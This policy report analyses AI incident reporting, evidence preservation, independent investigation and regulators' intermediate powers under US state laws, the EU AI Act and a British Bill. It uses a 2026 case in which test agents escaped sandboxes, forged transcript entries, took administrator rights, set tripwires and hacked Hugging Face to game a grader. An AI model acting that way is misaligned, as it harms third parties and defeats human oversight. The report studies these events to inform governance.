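Suppose that in February 2027 a large frontier developer discovers that one of its agents has broken into another company's server and copied some files. Nobody is hurt. The developer operates in all three states and has signed the European code. Counting from the discovery at hour 0, its deadlines would be:

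- Hour 24: nothing, because nobody's life is at risk.
- Hour 72: reports to New York and Illinois, but only if the agent deceived the developer in a way that showed a higher risk of catastrophe.
- Hour 120: a report to the AI Office, if this counts as a serious cybersecurity breach.
- Hour 360: a report to California, on the same condition as in New York and Illinois.

If the agent only got in through an unsecured entry point, the developer would have no duty to report the incident to the American states. Britain's Bill, if in force by then, would require the server's owner to report it, provided the owner was a regulated organisation and the impact was significant. The owner would have 24 hours from when it noticed the break-in, which could be days after the developer did.

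The server might instead belong to a hospital in Chicago and control life-support equipment. Even then, the 24-hour rule applies only when a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk, and a loss of control becomes a critical safety incident only once it has caused death or injury. Read literally, these laws do not require the developer to warn anyone until a patient is hurt, unless the agent also deceived the developer. A court might well reject that reading, and most companies would surely call the hospital anyway. A legislature could remove the doubt by adding the words "or is likely to cause".

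### A proposal to report broken safety claims

Before any of the 2026 break-ins, Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a different trigger in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). Under this scheme, a developer would have to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system. This is a structured argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat, built from specific claims with evidence for each. A developer might claim, for example, that its system cannot help someone without cybersecurity training to find and exploit software flaws. The evidence could be a trial in which novices did no better with the system than without it.

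After release, any event that weakens a claim would count as an incident, even if it did no harm. The developer would have to report it to a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest, describing what led to it, its effects and the steps taken so far. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, investigate the cause and require every relevant developer to improve its safeguards.

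In Ortega's example, someone uses an AI system to write convincing fraudulent emails to employees of an electricity grid operator. The developer had claimed that users could not bypass the system's safeguards, so the emails are evidence against that claim even if nobody has opened one. The developer calls the agency six hours after finding out, and the agency warns the grid operator.

The model for reporting AI near misses comes from other dangerous industries. Ortega cites a nuclear operator in Connecticut that had to notify the regulator in 2024 because a secondary containment facility had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor was about to melt down. Nuclear plants must report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on severity. American laboratories must report within 24 hours when a genetically modified organism escapes containment, even if nobody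 comes close to falling ill.

These industries also tell staff fairly precisely what to report. Ortega contrasts this with the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, which covers events that "could plausibly lead" to serious harm. An on-call engineer may be unable to tell whether an attack on a water plant could plausibly become a national emergency. It should be easier to check whether an event contradicts a written claim, because the developer did most of the thinking in advance.

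Such a trigger could have required a report much earlier in the 2026 break-in. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. If the company had filed a claim that its agents could not leave their sandboxes, that observation would have disproved it, and a report would have been due the next day, weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. The state laws would not have required anyone to report an escape that had hurt no one, unless it also met the deception test.

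But Ortega's own scheme would probably have missed it too, because it covers only publicly released systems and most of the activity came from an internal research model. The scheme would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, but OpenAI ran its test without some of the usual safeguards, so the results would not have disproved a claim that the safeguards worked. Ortega mentions that developers could in principle write cases for internal use as well, an extension that looks essential after July 2026.

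A more basic problem, which Ortega acknowledges, is that a developer that makes fewer claims has fewer incidents to report. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case and insist on broad claims, such as that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But broad claims bring back the vagueness that the scheme should remove. Our engineer on call would find an "unacceptable" risk as hard to recognise as a "plausible" one. The agency would have to insist on specific claims as well, and it would need enough expertise to know which ones were missing. Ortega also leaves open how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim.

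The states already require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model. A legislature could require them to report any event that contradicts a published assessment, which would add a near-miss duty without creating a new kind of document. That duty would also need to cover assessments of internal use, which developers send to the state in confidence.

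### What companies reported in 2026

California's Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature its first summary on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary should make it clearer how many reports the state has received. A count of zero would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that developers had no serious incidents or that the definition excluded the ones they had.

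Most public information about AI incidents comes from companies and journalists. Fischer and Presta describe two incidents that companies disclosed late. In the first, OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but waited a month before emailing the Australian government at a general public inbox. In the second, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

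OpenAI later apologised to Australia and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. The British two-stage report is designed to prevent this delay, since the first notice requires so little information that a company cannot reasonably wait for its investigators. A duty to report also needs a named recipient. Even a well-meaning company will lose time if it has to find out whom to notify, and the agents' next victim may be in a country where the company has never dealt with a regulator.

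OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, even though it may not have had to. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. If the office had accepted a thin report, other companies would have learned that thin reports are enough. But companies may also learn that a report they were not clearly required to file can start an investigation. A clearer definition of a reportable incident would help, because a company that knows it must file a report has no reason to debate whether to volunteer one.

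The gap between the laws and the events of 2026 is widest for internal testing. The Hugging Face and Gemini break-ins both happened during tests, before any ordinary customer was involved. The American definitions cover internal use, but they require physical injury or a catastrophe, and agents in a test tend to do smaller and stranger things first. If California's count of OpenAI's losses of control is right, most of that company's near misses are missing from the public record.

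### Is early notice worth the cost?

One objection to a broad duty, as to China's rule on events that might grow, is that officials would receive too many reports of minor incidents. A regulator could require urgent reports only when the system is still out of control or has reached someone else's computers, and take the rest in a monthly list. The quarterly summaries of internal risk under the state laws could already include such a list. The list would arrive too late to stop an attack, but an analyst could use it to see whether agents at two companies had learned the same trick.

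Self-incrimination is harder to solve. American companies, unlike individuals, have no constitutional right to withhold evidence that incriminates them, and none of the three state laws prevents officials from using a report against the company that filed it. In Illinois the report goes directly to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for penalties under the Act. New York's office must consider forwarding reports to the state's attorney general. All three states can also fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published safety framework, so a developer that honestly reports what went wrong may be admitting to a violation.

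A rational company will compare that exposure with the fine for not reporting, which is at most $1 million for a first violation. It will also know that others may discover the incident, as Hugging Face did. Larger fines would give companies more reason to report, and so would limited legal protection for those that do. A legislature could bar prosecutors from using the report itself as evidence while letting them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. Full immunity would go too far, because a company could then escape liability for a reckless test by reporting it promptly.

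Keeping reports confidential makes it easier for companies to be candid and keeps details of unfixed security flaws away from attackers. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether a company reported an incident or what the government did with the report. The yearly summaries will contain only anonymous, aggregated information, and the first are not due until 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

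Early reports are useful if the officials who receive them can act on them. On 5–7 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken administrator rights. OpenAI would have had to report this by 10 July if the RAISE Act had been in force and the company had judged that the facts met the Act's deception test. Hugging Face told law enforcement about an unknown AI attacker by 16 July. An official with both reports could have asked OpenAI on 16 July whether its agents were responsible, four days before the two companies compared stolen credentials. However, a state office that handles few such cases might not have had both reports or understood them.

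Sharing the information would also require better rules on who can see it. None of the three state laws requires a developer whose agents attack another organisation to tell that organisation, and they provide for sharing reports only with other government bodies. Britain's Bill would require data centres and digital and managed service providers to identify and warn customers probably affected by an incident. It would also let regulators alert other organisations where necessary to prevent similar incidents. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in this attack, so even the British duty to warn customers would not have covered it.

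## Preserving evidence and investigating causes

Officials learn from a first report that something has gone wrong, but they need records to find out why, and an AI system can destroy records very quickly. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live databases of PocketOS Software, along with the backups, in nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* The most recent surviving copy was three months old. The agent was using a credential with too many permissions, and no attacker was involved. An agent with the same permissions could as easily have deleted the logs of its own actions.

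### The records and how they get lost

Investigators need at least six kinds of record to reconstruct an AI incident. Tool calls, in the second row of the table, are the instructions an agent sends to another program, for example to run a command or open a web page.

| Record | What it can show | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | What people asked for, and whether the system did something else | The company deletes them on a schedule or at a user's request |
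| Agents' actions and tool calls | The order of events, command by command | A reset wipes recent history, or an agent falsifies an entry |
| Access records | Which accounts and servers the system reached, and with whose credentials | Servers overwrite old logs, or an intruder with administrator rights deletes them |
| The exact model version and its settings | Whether the behaviour recurs when investigators run the model again | The company retrains, replaces or deletes the model |
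| Monitoring alerts | When staff could first have known | Staff dismiss an alert and the software discards it |
| Operators' attempts to regain control | Which measures worked, and how long they took | Staff work by phone and write nothing down |

Investigators have to compare these records with one another, because any of them can mislead. During the Hugging Face break-in, some agents learned to make their transcripts display one command while the computer ran another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) of METR and Redwood Research, found such falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All of these entries were small, obvious tests. To catch a subtler forgery, an investigator would need a second log that the agents could not reach, such as one kept by the server they were attacking.

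A model's name isn't enough to identify the version involved in an incident. Someone testing the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol after the break-in might see its cybersecurity filters block a request and wrongly conclude that the model could not have taken part. An investigator therefore needs the weights, the operator's standing instructions, the list of tools and the state of every safeguard. Even then, the model may behave differently on a second run because its output is partly random. One failed attempt to reproduce an incident therefore proves little.

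The last row of the table is the easiest to neglect. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the test, and this is known only because somebody recorded the advice. Without that record, the break-in would look like a purely technical failure.

### Stopping a system without destroying the evidence

When staff switch off a computer, they erase its working memory, which may hold running programs, open connections and stolen passwords. If they leave it on, the AI system can do more harm and tamper with the logs. Leaving equipment on has also destroyed evidence in aviation. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024, nobody stopped the cockpit voice recorder in time, and it recorded over the sound of the accident.

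A snapshot, a complete copy of a machine's disk and memory at one moment, eases the conflict between stopping a system and preserving evidence. Staff first cut the machine off from the network, which ends most of the danger. They then pause it, copy its disk and memory to storage that the agents can't reach, and only then shut it down. If cutting the network doesn't contain the system, they should shut it down at once and accept the loss of evidence.

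Running an AI model does not change its weights, so one copy of the weights is enough for all the agents that ran on it, unless the company was training the model at the time. The agents differ only in their transcripts and the contents of their sandboxes. Sandboxes are harder to preserve because there can be so many of them. OpenAI's test launched tens of thousands of agents. If each sandbox held 20 gigabytes, 10,000 of them would fill 200 terabytes, and copying them would take hours that a responder may not have. A sensible rule would require companies to keep every transcript and access log, but full copies of only some sandboxes.

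Some evidence also lies outside the company. The agents at OpenAI reached the internet through a sandbox they had hacked, which a customer of the cloud company Modal had rented. OpenAI could not take a snapshot of that sandbox by itself. The agents had also set up automatic tripwires to send information back to the message board after an agent finished its task and stopped running. Anyone who shut down the agents but left the network open would have missed these tripwires.

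A snapshot is also less reliable if it is taken late, because the records may already have been altered. OpenAI copied the main message board on 20 July, a week after the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. By 19 July agents had administrator rights over the computers that held the board, so they could have edited it before anyone copied it. Wijk and colleagues think this unlikely, since every deletion attempt they saw had failed, but they could not rule it out. Automatic daily copies, kept where no agent could write to them, would have shown whether the board had been edited.

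### What METR's inquiry could and could not establish

The board copy contained about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million were messages or fragments of files, which the investigators pieced together into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The transcripts included the agents' written reasoning, and most were extremely long. The investigators also talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

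Wijk and colleagues' most useful conclusion is that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI wrote that they had searched other companies' systems for answers. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are unintentionally impossible, and many agents had worked out that theirs was one of these. Within hours they had found a way to forge the data that served as proof of success. But they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the proof the wrong way, so they broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about this grader.

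The agents attacked another company to get around such a check, but OpenAI had never switched one on, so they could have passed by submitting their forged proof.

An investigator with only Hugging Face's server logs would have seen thousands of actions that looked like data theft. Knowing the agents' motives matters for prevention, because better protection for the answers would have done nothing about agents that weren't mainly after them, while removing the impossible tasks might have removed much of the reason to cheat. Lawyers will also ask whether the agents knew the attack was out of scope. Their reasoning shows that they recognised it was, and over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in anyway.

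To test how complete their records were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this, they believe their transcripts cover the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but only a little over 90% of the activity itself, partly because resets had wiped parts of the history. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

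The investigators reached this coverage only on their third visit. For the first two, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample tends to leave out agents that saw the board but stayed out of the attack. After the investigators objected to the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, and the investigators substantially revised the report. A regulator that accepts the first batch of files a company offers may get a similarly partial picture, even if the company is trying to help.

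Several gaps remained:

- They could not question the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and barred its own researchers from it too.
- They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.
- They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage or the company's own investigation.
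- They could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July.

The first gap shows that containment and investigation can conflict even after the emergency ends. Locking the model away on 23 July was right, but an investigator who can only read records of what the model did cannot change one condition, such as removing the impossible tasks, and see whether it still attacks. OpenAI kept the model, so somebody could still run that experiment on isolated computers.

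The investigators also relied on a model that was involved in the attack. There was far too much text for three people to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had plainly behaved deceptively. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident that they would have. A government inquiry should use a model from a different developer, and preferably two.

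### The European rule

Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, a provider that investigates a serious incident may not alter the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. This restricts investigations, so it probably does not stop a company from switching a system off in an emergency. Once the company has informed the authorities, it does not need their permission to make the change, and Article 73 does not require it to keep a copy of the unaltered system. An official who receives such a notice should therefore ask for a snapshot of the system immediately.

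Other articles require providers and operators of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That would have been long enough for the Hugging Face case, in which less than two months passed between the first warning sign and OpenAI's public disclosure. But all these requirements apply only to high-risk systems, and the delay to the high-risk rules affects them too. They don't cover a general-purpose model in an internal test.

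### The British clause on AI agents

Britain's government wants wider powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, said the government was considering how the Bill could deal with AI cyber risks and loss of control. Narayan's examples were finding and reporting near misses, reducing AI-driven risk across organisations, and understanding incidents properly so that others can learn from them. The government tabled an amendment on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, and the House of Lords agreed to the new clause a week later.

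The clause and the government's factsheet on it, *Agentic AI resilience measures*, cover preserving evidence, notifying affected organisations, inspections, tests and expert reviews. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warns that ministers would have wide latitude to inspect AI companies and test their products, and could order developers to run their own tests. Companies that didn't comply could face sanctions. Later regulations would set out the details, after the government has consulted industry.

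How much evidence survives would depend mostly on the details of the regulations. They would have to settle which records a company must keep and for how long, whether it must keep the model as well as the logs, and when the duty begins. If the duty begins when an inspector sends an order, a company can lawfully delete its logs every week until then. A duty that began when staff first suspected an incident would have protected more of the record in the Hugging Face case, where a team saw agents breaking the rules in late May.

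The notice provisions also affect the evidence, because a victim who does not know of a break-in will let its logs expire. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that, under the Bill's general rules, customers would be warned only after the full 72-hour report. The main intrusion at Hugging Face was over in less than 72 hours. To help a victim in Hugging Face's position, the regulations under the new clause would also have to require notice to any affected organisation, whether or not it is a customer.

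Smith mainly objects to the clause's reach. If a British energy company or data centre uses an AI model, the model's developer could come under the Bill as a critical supplier, wherever the developer is based. Britain depends on American and Chinese models, and Smith fears that more regulation would delay access to them. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Those delays happened without the clause, so the figures don't measure its effect. A power to inspect after an incident should deter releases less than a power to demand tests beforehand, and the regulations could treat the two powers separately.

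These powers may also be hard to enforce abroad. A British inspector cannot enter a data centre in California without permission. If a developer refused to hand over its logs, Britain could penalise it or make selling to British customers harder, but neither step would recover a deleted transcript.

Smith also complains about the lack of scrutiny, and here the dates support the complaint. The Lords committee examined the Bill on 1 and 3 September, more than six weeks before the clause existed, as UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) records. Smith expected 26 October to be the only real chance to examine the clause, but the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. As of 5 December 2026, the Bill was not yet law, and the Lords were due to consider it again on 7 December.

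### Privacy, trade secrets and legal privilege

Prompts can be the most private records a company holds, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. A duty to preserve them conflicts with any promise the company has made to delete them. In 2025 a federal court in New York, hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. The order lasted for months and affected a huge number of people with no connection to the case.

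An incident rule can be much narrower, covering only the accounts, agents and days involved. It can also require the company to seal the records at once and allow an investigator to open them only with authorisation. Internal tests raise fewer privacy problems because most of the text comes from machines, but stolen personal data can still end up in the evidence. OpenAI's agents, for example, accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face.

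Trade secrets are harder to handle in a case like OpenAI's. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the published version to 30 direct quotations, so the investigators had to paraphrase some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. Those details are plausibly trade secrets, but the model's training may also have caused its behaviour. A statutory inspector could read everything and withhold the sensitive parts only from the public, so at least one outsider would know whether the redactions mattered.

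Legal privilege, which keeps a client's communications with its lawyers confidential, can hide an entire investigation. Companies often have their lawyers hire the forensic experts after a breach, hoping that privilege will cover the experts' report. This does not always work. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give such a report to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have commissioned a similar one anyway. Privilege also protects only communications, not the underlying facts. A preservation law should therefore cover logs, model versions and alerts, which exist whether or not lawyers are involved, and exclude lawyers' memos.

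### Who should investigate

OpenAI investigated itself first, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says it brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings. METR was more independent, since it took no payment apart from the credits and published its own report. But OpenAI set the dates that the inquiry covered, added one of its seven questions and could remove almost any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

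Investigators who need a company's permission have to accept its terms. In a comment on the LessWrong forum's post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader blamed OpenAI for its "extremely restrictive terms" and called for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air crashes. If companies won't grant this access, the reader wants legislation to require it for incidents above a set severity.

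After a plane crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes control of the wreckage and can compel companies to produce documents. Airlines and manufacturers contribute experts who work under its direction, but their lawyers and insurers may not take part. The agency looks for causes and does not assign blame. American law bars the use of its final reports in lawsuits for damages, though the facts its investigators collect can still be used in court. Similar protection would make AI companies more willing to report incidents. The NTSB also has no power to regulate airlines, so it can criticise the regulator freely.

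Britain should take note of that last point. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models before release and, according to Narayan, is also helping the government plan its response to incidents with AI agents. If a model the institute had tested caused serious harm, the inquiry would have to cover the quality of those tests, and someone outside the institute would have to judge it.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says an investigator needs to be able to run every model involved, have complete transcripts or the environments to reconstruct events, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, METR got the interviews and most of the transcripts. It could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model, and training was outside its remit. What it lacked is what would be most likely to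 explain why the agents behaved as they did.

A full inquiry of this kind would be slow. NTSB investigations often take a year or more, and a developer may replace its model several times in that period. METR suggests that narrower first investigations could establish the basic facts sooner, much as the NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report within about 30 days. That pace is realistic, since METR published 28 days after agreeing terms with OpenAI. Deeper investigation can follow as long as the model still exists. American companies must keep relevant evidence while they face a lawsuit, which should protect OpenAI's prototype for now, but that duty will end when the cases do.

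## Measures short of a shutdown

Finding the cause of an AI incident can take a year, but officials usually have to decide within days whether the system may keep running. Intermediate measures let them limit or correct the system while most people keep using it. The table lists eight steps, roughly from least to most intrusive. The first two don't restrict the system, but officials often need their results to choose among the others. The times are rough estimates for a cooperative company that runs its own model.

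| Measure | What it stops | How fast | Cost to users | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information demand | Nothing directly | Days to weeks | None | The company answers late, thinly or wrongly |
| Ordered test | Nothing directly | Weeks | None, unless it delays a product | The tester lacks access, or the model behaves differently in the test |
| Fix by a deadline | The known flaw | Days to weeks | Small | The fix misses a variant, and harm continues until the deadline |
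| Blocking one function | One kind of harm, such as writing attack code | Hours | Honest users lose the function too | Users reword their requests |
| Limiting users or volume | Misuse by strangers, and attacks that need many runs | Hours to days | Some people lose access and others wait | Attackers borrow or steal approved accounts |
| Suspending new customers | Growth of the problem | Hours | Newcomers wait | The attacker already has an account |
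| Return to an older model | Flaws that arrived with the new one | Hours, if the old one is ready to run | Worse answers, and software that no longer works properly | The old model has the same flaw |
| Market withdrawal | Customers' use in that market | Days | Everything that depends on the model | Internal use, foreign sales and downloaded copies continue |

Officials can combine these measures or skip some of them. Suspending new sign-ups is a mild enough step for the first day of a scare, while the company is still answering questions. It helps most when the danger grows with the number of users.

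Blocking one function of a model can also hinder defenders, because they often need the same skills as attackers. Hugging Face had this problem when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on it. Exempting users whose identity the model provider has checked would reduce the problem, but it would also give attackers a reason to steal those users' accounts.

Going back to an older model can also cause problems that are easy to overlook. A hospital may have tested its software only with the new version, and the old one may lack recent safety fixes. A regulator who wants this option in an emergency should require companies to keep the previous version ready to run.

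Measures aimed at customers don't affect a model that a company is testing internally. An official would instead need to order the company to cut the agents off from the internet, cancel their credentials or cap how many run at once. Such an order on 27 June might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in without ending OpenAI's test.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU has a detailed set of these powers, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to use them against the developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and keeps the formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that escalate in sequence, with fines behind them:

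1. Demand information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer's technical documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.
2. Test the model. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting the board of national representatives. It may do so if the information it has is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. An alert from the Act's scientific panel can prompt such a test.
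3. Request measures. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to meet its documentation duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may hold a dialogue first. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.
4. Fine. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer for infringing the Act, and also for ignoring a demand for information, a request for access or a requested measure. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

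A "request" under Article 93 is close to an order, since refusing one can bring a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but it can request a withdrawal or recall without that finding, as long as the measure is "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, these conditions make the harshest measure easier to justify than a milder one, though a court would probably still want strong evidence for it.

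The Commission set out the procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Commission inspectors can demand any level of access that the developer's employees have, including access to the model weights and the computers that host the model. They can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what they tested. METR had far less access at OpenAI, where it could not run the main model.

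The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, but it has to consider whether they had contracts with the developer in the previous 12 months. That rule protects their independence but could count against METR and others who know the models best. The Commission will need outsiders for some time. Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and the Commission does not expect the EU's own capacity for evaluating models to be operational until 2027.

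The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings and without first evaluating the model. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it finds *prima facie*, meaning on a first look at the evidence, that the developer broke the Act.

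The shortcut has four weaknesses. The Commission cannot use it against a dangerous model whose developer has complied with the Act. The regulation sets no maximum duration for an interim measure. None of the four articles above mentions interim measures, so a developer could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that the legislature had not granted. Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim measure among the grounds for a fine.

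A developer facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. After receiving them, it can see the Commission's file, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally read the documents without redactions. For other measures, Article 94 gives developers the hearing rights in the EU's general product rules, which normally allow a company at least ten working days to respond before an order takes effect. In an urgent case, the authority can act first, but it must hear the company as soon as possible and review the order promptly.

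The Commission can reopen a closed case if the measures turn out not to work, the developer breaks its commitments, or the Commission relied on misleading information. This matters because a fix to an AI system may appear to work for weeks before failing.

### The EU's powers over AI systems

For AI systems, such as a recruitment tool or a medical assistant, national market surveillance authorities usually act instead of the Commission. Article 79 sets out their procedure:

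1. The authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, and evaluates whether it complies with the Act.
2. If the system does not comply, the authority requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority chooses the deadline, which can be no more than 15 working days and may be shorter under other product laws.
3. If the company does not do enough in time, the authority restricts or bans the system on its national market, or has it withdrawn or recalled. These measures are provisional.
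4. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, and includes the company's arguments. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. The period is 30 days if the company has broken one of the Act's outright prohibitions.

An authority has to evaluate a system before it can set a deadline for the company to correct a fault, and the company gets that chance before a ban. If the danger is obvious, the deadline could be one day. This procedure suits a biased recruitment tool much better than an agent that can spread through a company's servers within hours.

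Under Article 82, an authority can also require measures against a high-risk system that complies with every rule but is still dangerous. The Commission's interim power over models has no equivalent provision.

Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79*. But because the high-risk rules were delayed, it will have little effect on high-risk systems before December 2027. Until then, the procedure is useful mainly against practices the Act bans and breaches of the few other duties already in force.

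The AI Office handles systems that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT. Under the amended Article 75, it must notify the national authority before it restricts or recalls such a system. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* sets out the powers that the July 2026 amendments added. Inspectors can enter a company's premises, copy its records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also order a company to keep all the data the inspectors consider necessary, which fills part of the gap in the evidence rules. But these powers apply to AI systems, not to models on their own, and inspectors cannot use them to enter premises outside the EU.

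### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers over models in August 2026, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). According to Euronews (2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*), the AI Office also sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Constantin (2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*) reports that the Commission's first requests cover security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

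Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As far as the public knew, the EU was still at the first of its four steps more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

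Some lawyers doubt that it can go much further, because both companies' agents escaped during tests. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. OpenAI's main model was an internal prototype in a test, so it seems to fit the second exemption well.

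According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that developers have to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before its release. That helps the Commission more with a model on its way to market than with a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell.

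Pistillo also argues that the Act can apply once a company starts using a model internally, unless the use is purely scientific. The Commission would have to show that OpenAI was using its prototype rather than just testing it. It would also have to show a link to the EU, since OpenAI is American and the relevant definition refers to a company's "own use in the Union".

The second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, so the agents' escape fits that definition poorly, even though they reached the real world.

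The Commission's best argument may rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU, the tests on it took place after it reached the market. But Sol played only a small part in the attack, so a case based on it would not cover most of what happened. If the Commission loses this argument, the EU could still restrict a dangerous product, but the legislature would have to narrow the exemption before the EU could restrict the experiments that produced the incidents of 2026.

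### Escalating only if a fix fails

The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, has proposed a simpler sequence based on how software companies already handle security flaws. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Michelle Lopes Maldonado suggests that the government tell the company about the problem in confidence and give it a fixed period to repair its safeguards and verify the repair. Regulators would escalate only if that failed, and would first try narrower restrictions, such as requiring extra safeguards on one dangerous function or limiting access to vetted users. Maldonado cites the limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 as proof that such options exist.

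The company would also receive written notice, a chance to respond and a way to appeal. Maldonado makes an exception for a credible risk of catastrophic harm, which could justify an immediate shutdown.

For a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, a sensible default is for the government to help the company fix the flaw confidentially. The company usually understands its safeguards better than the government does, and secrecy keeps the jailbreak from spreading. A company that expects help with a repair also has less reason to hide the flaw.

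The events of July show the risk of restricting a system only after a fix has failed. OpenAI's staff closed the gaps they knew of and restarted the tests, and the first proof that the fix had failed was the attack on Hugging Face. A safer rule would restrict the system while the company repairs it, and lift the restriction once someone other than the company has checked the repair.

Maldonado would also require the government to show that a dangerous capability is not already available in open-weight or foreign models before it restricts an American one. This requirement makes some sense for misuse, because attackers could switch models, but not for a loss of control. If an agent is breaking into a hospital, the government has reason to stop it even if a different model could have done the same.

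Maldonado acknowledges that the proposal works fully only for models that a company hosts itself. For open-weight models, Maldonado would have any required evaluation done before release.

### Why a scale beats a single switch

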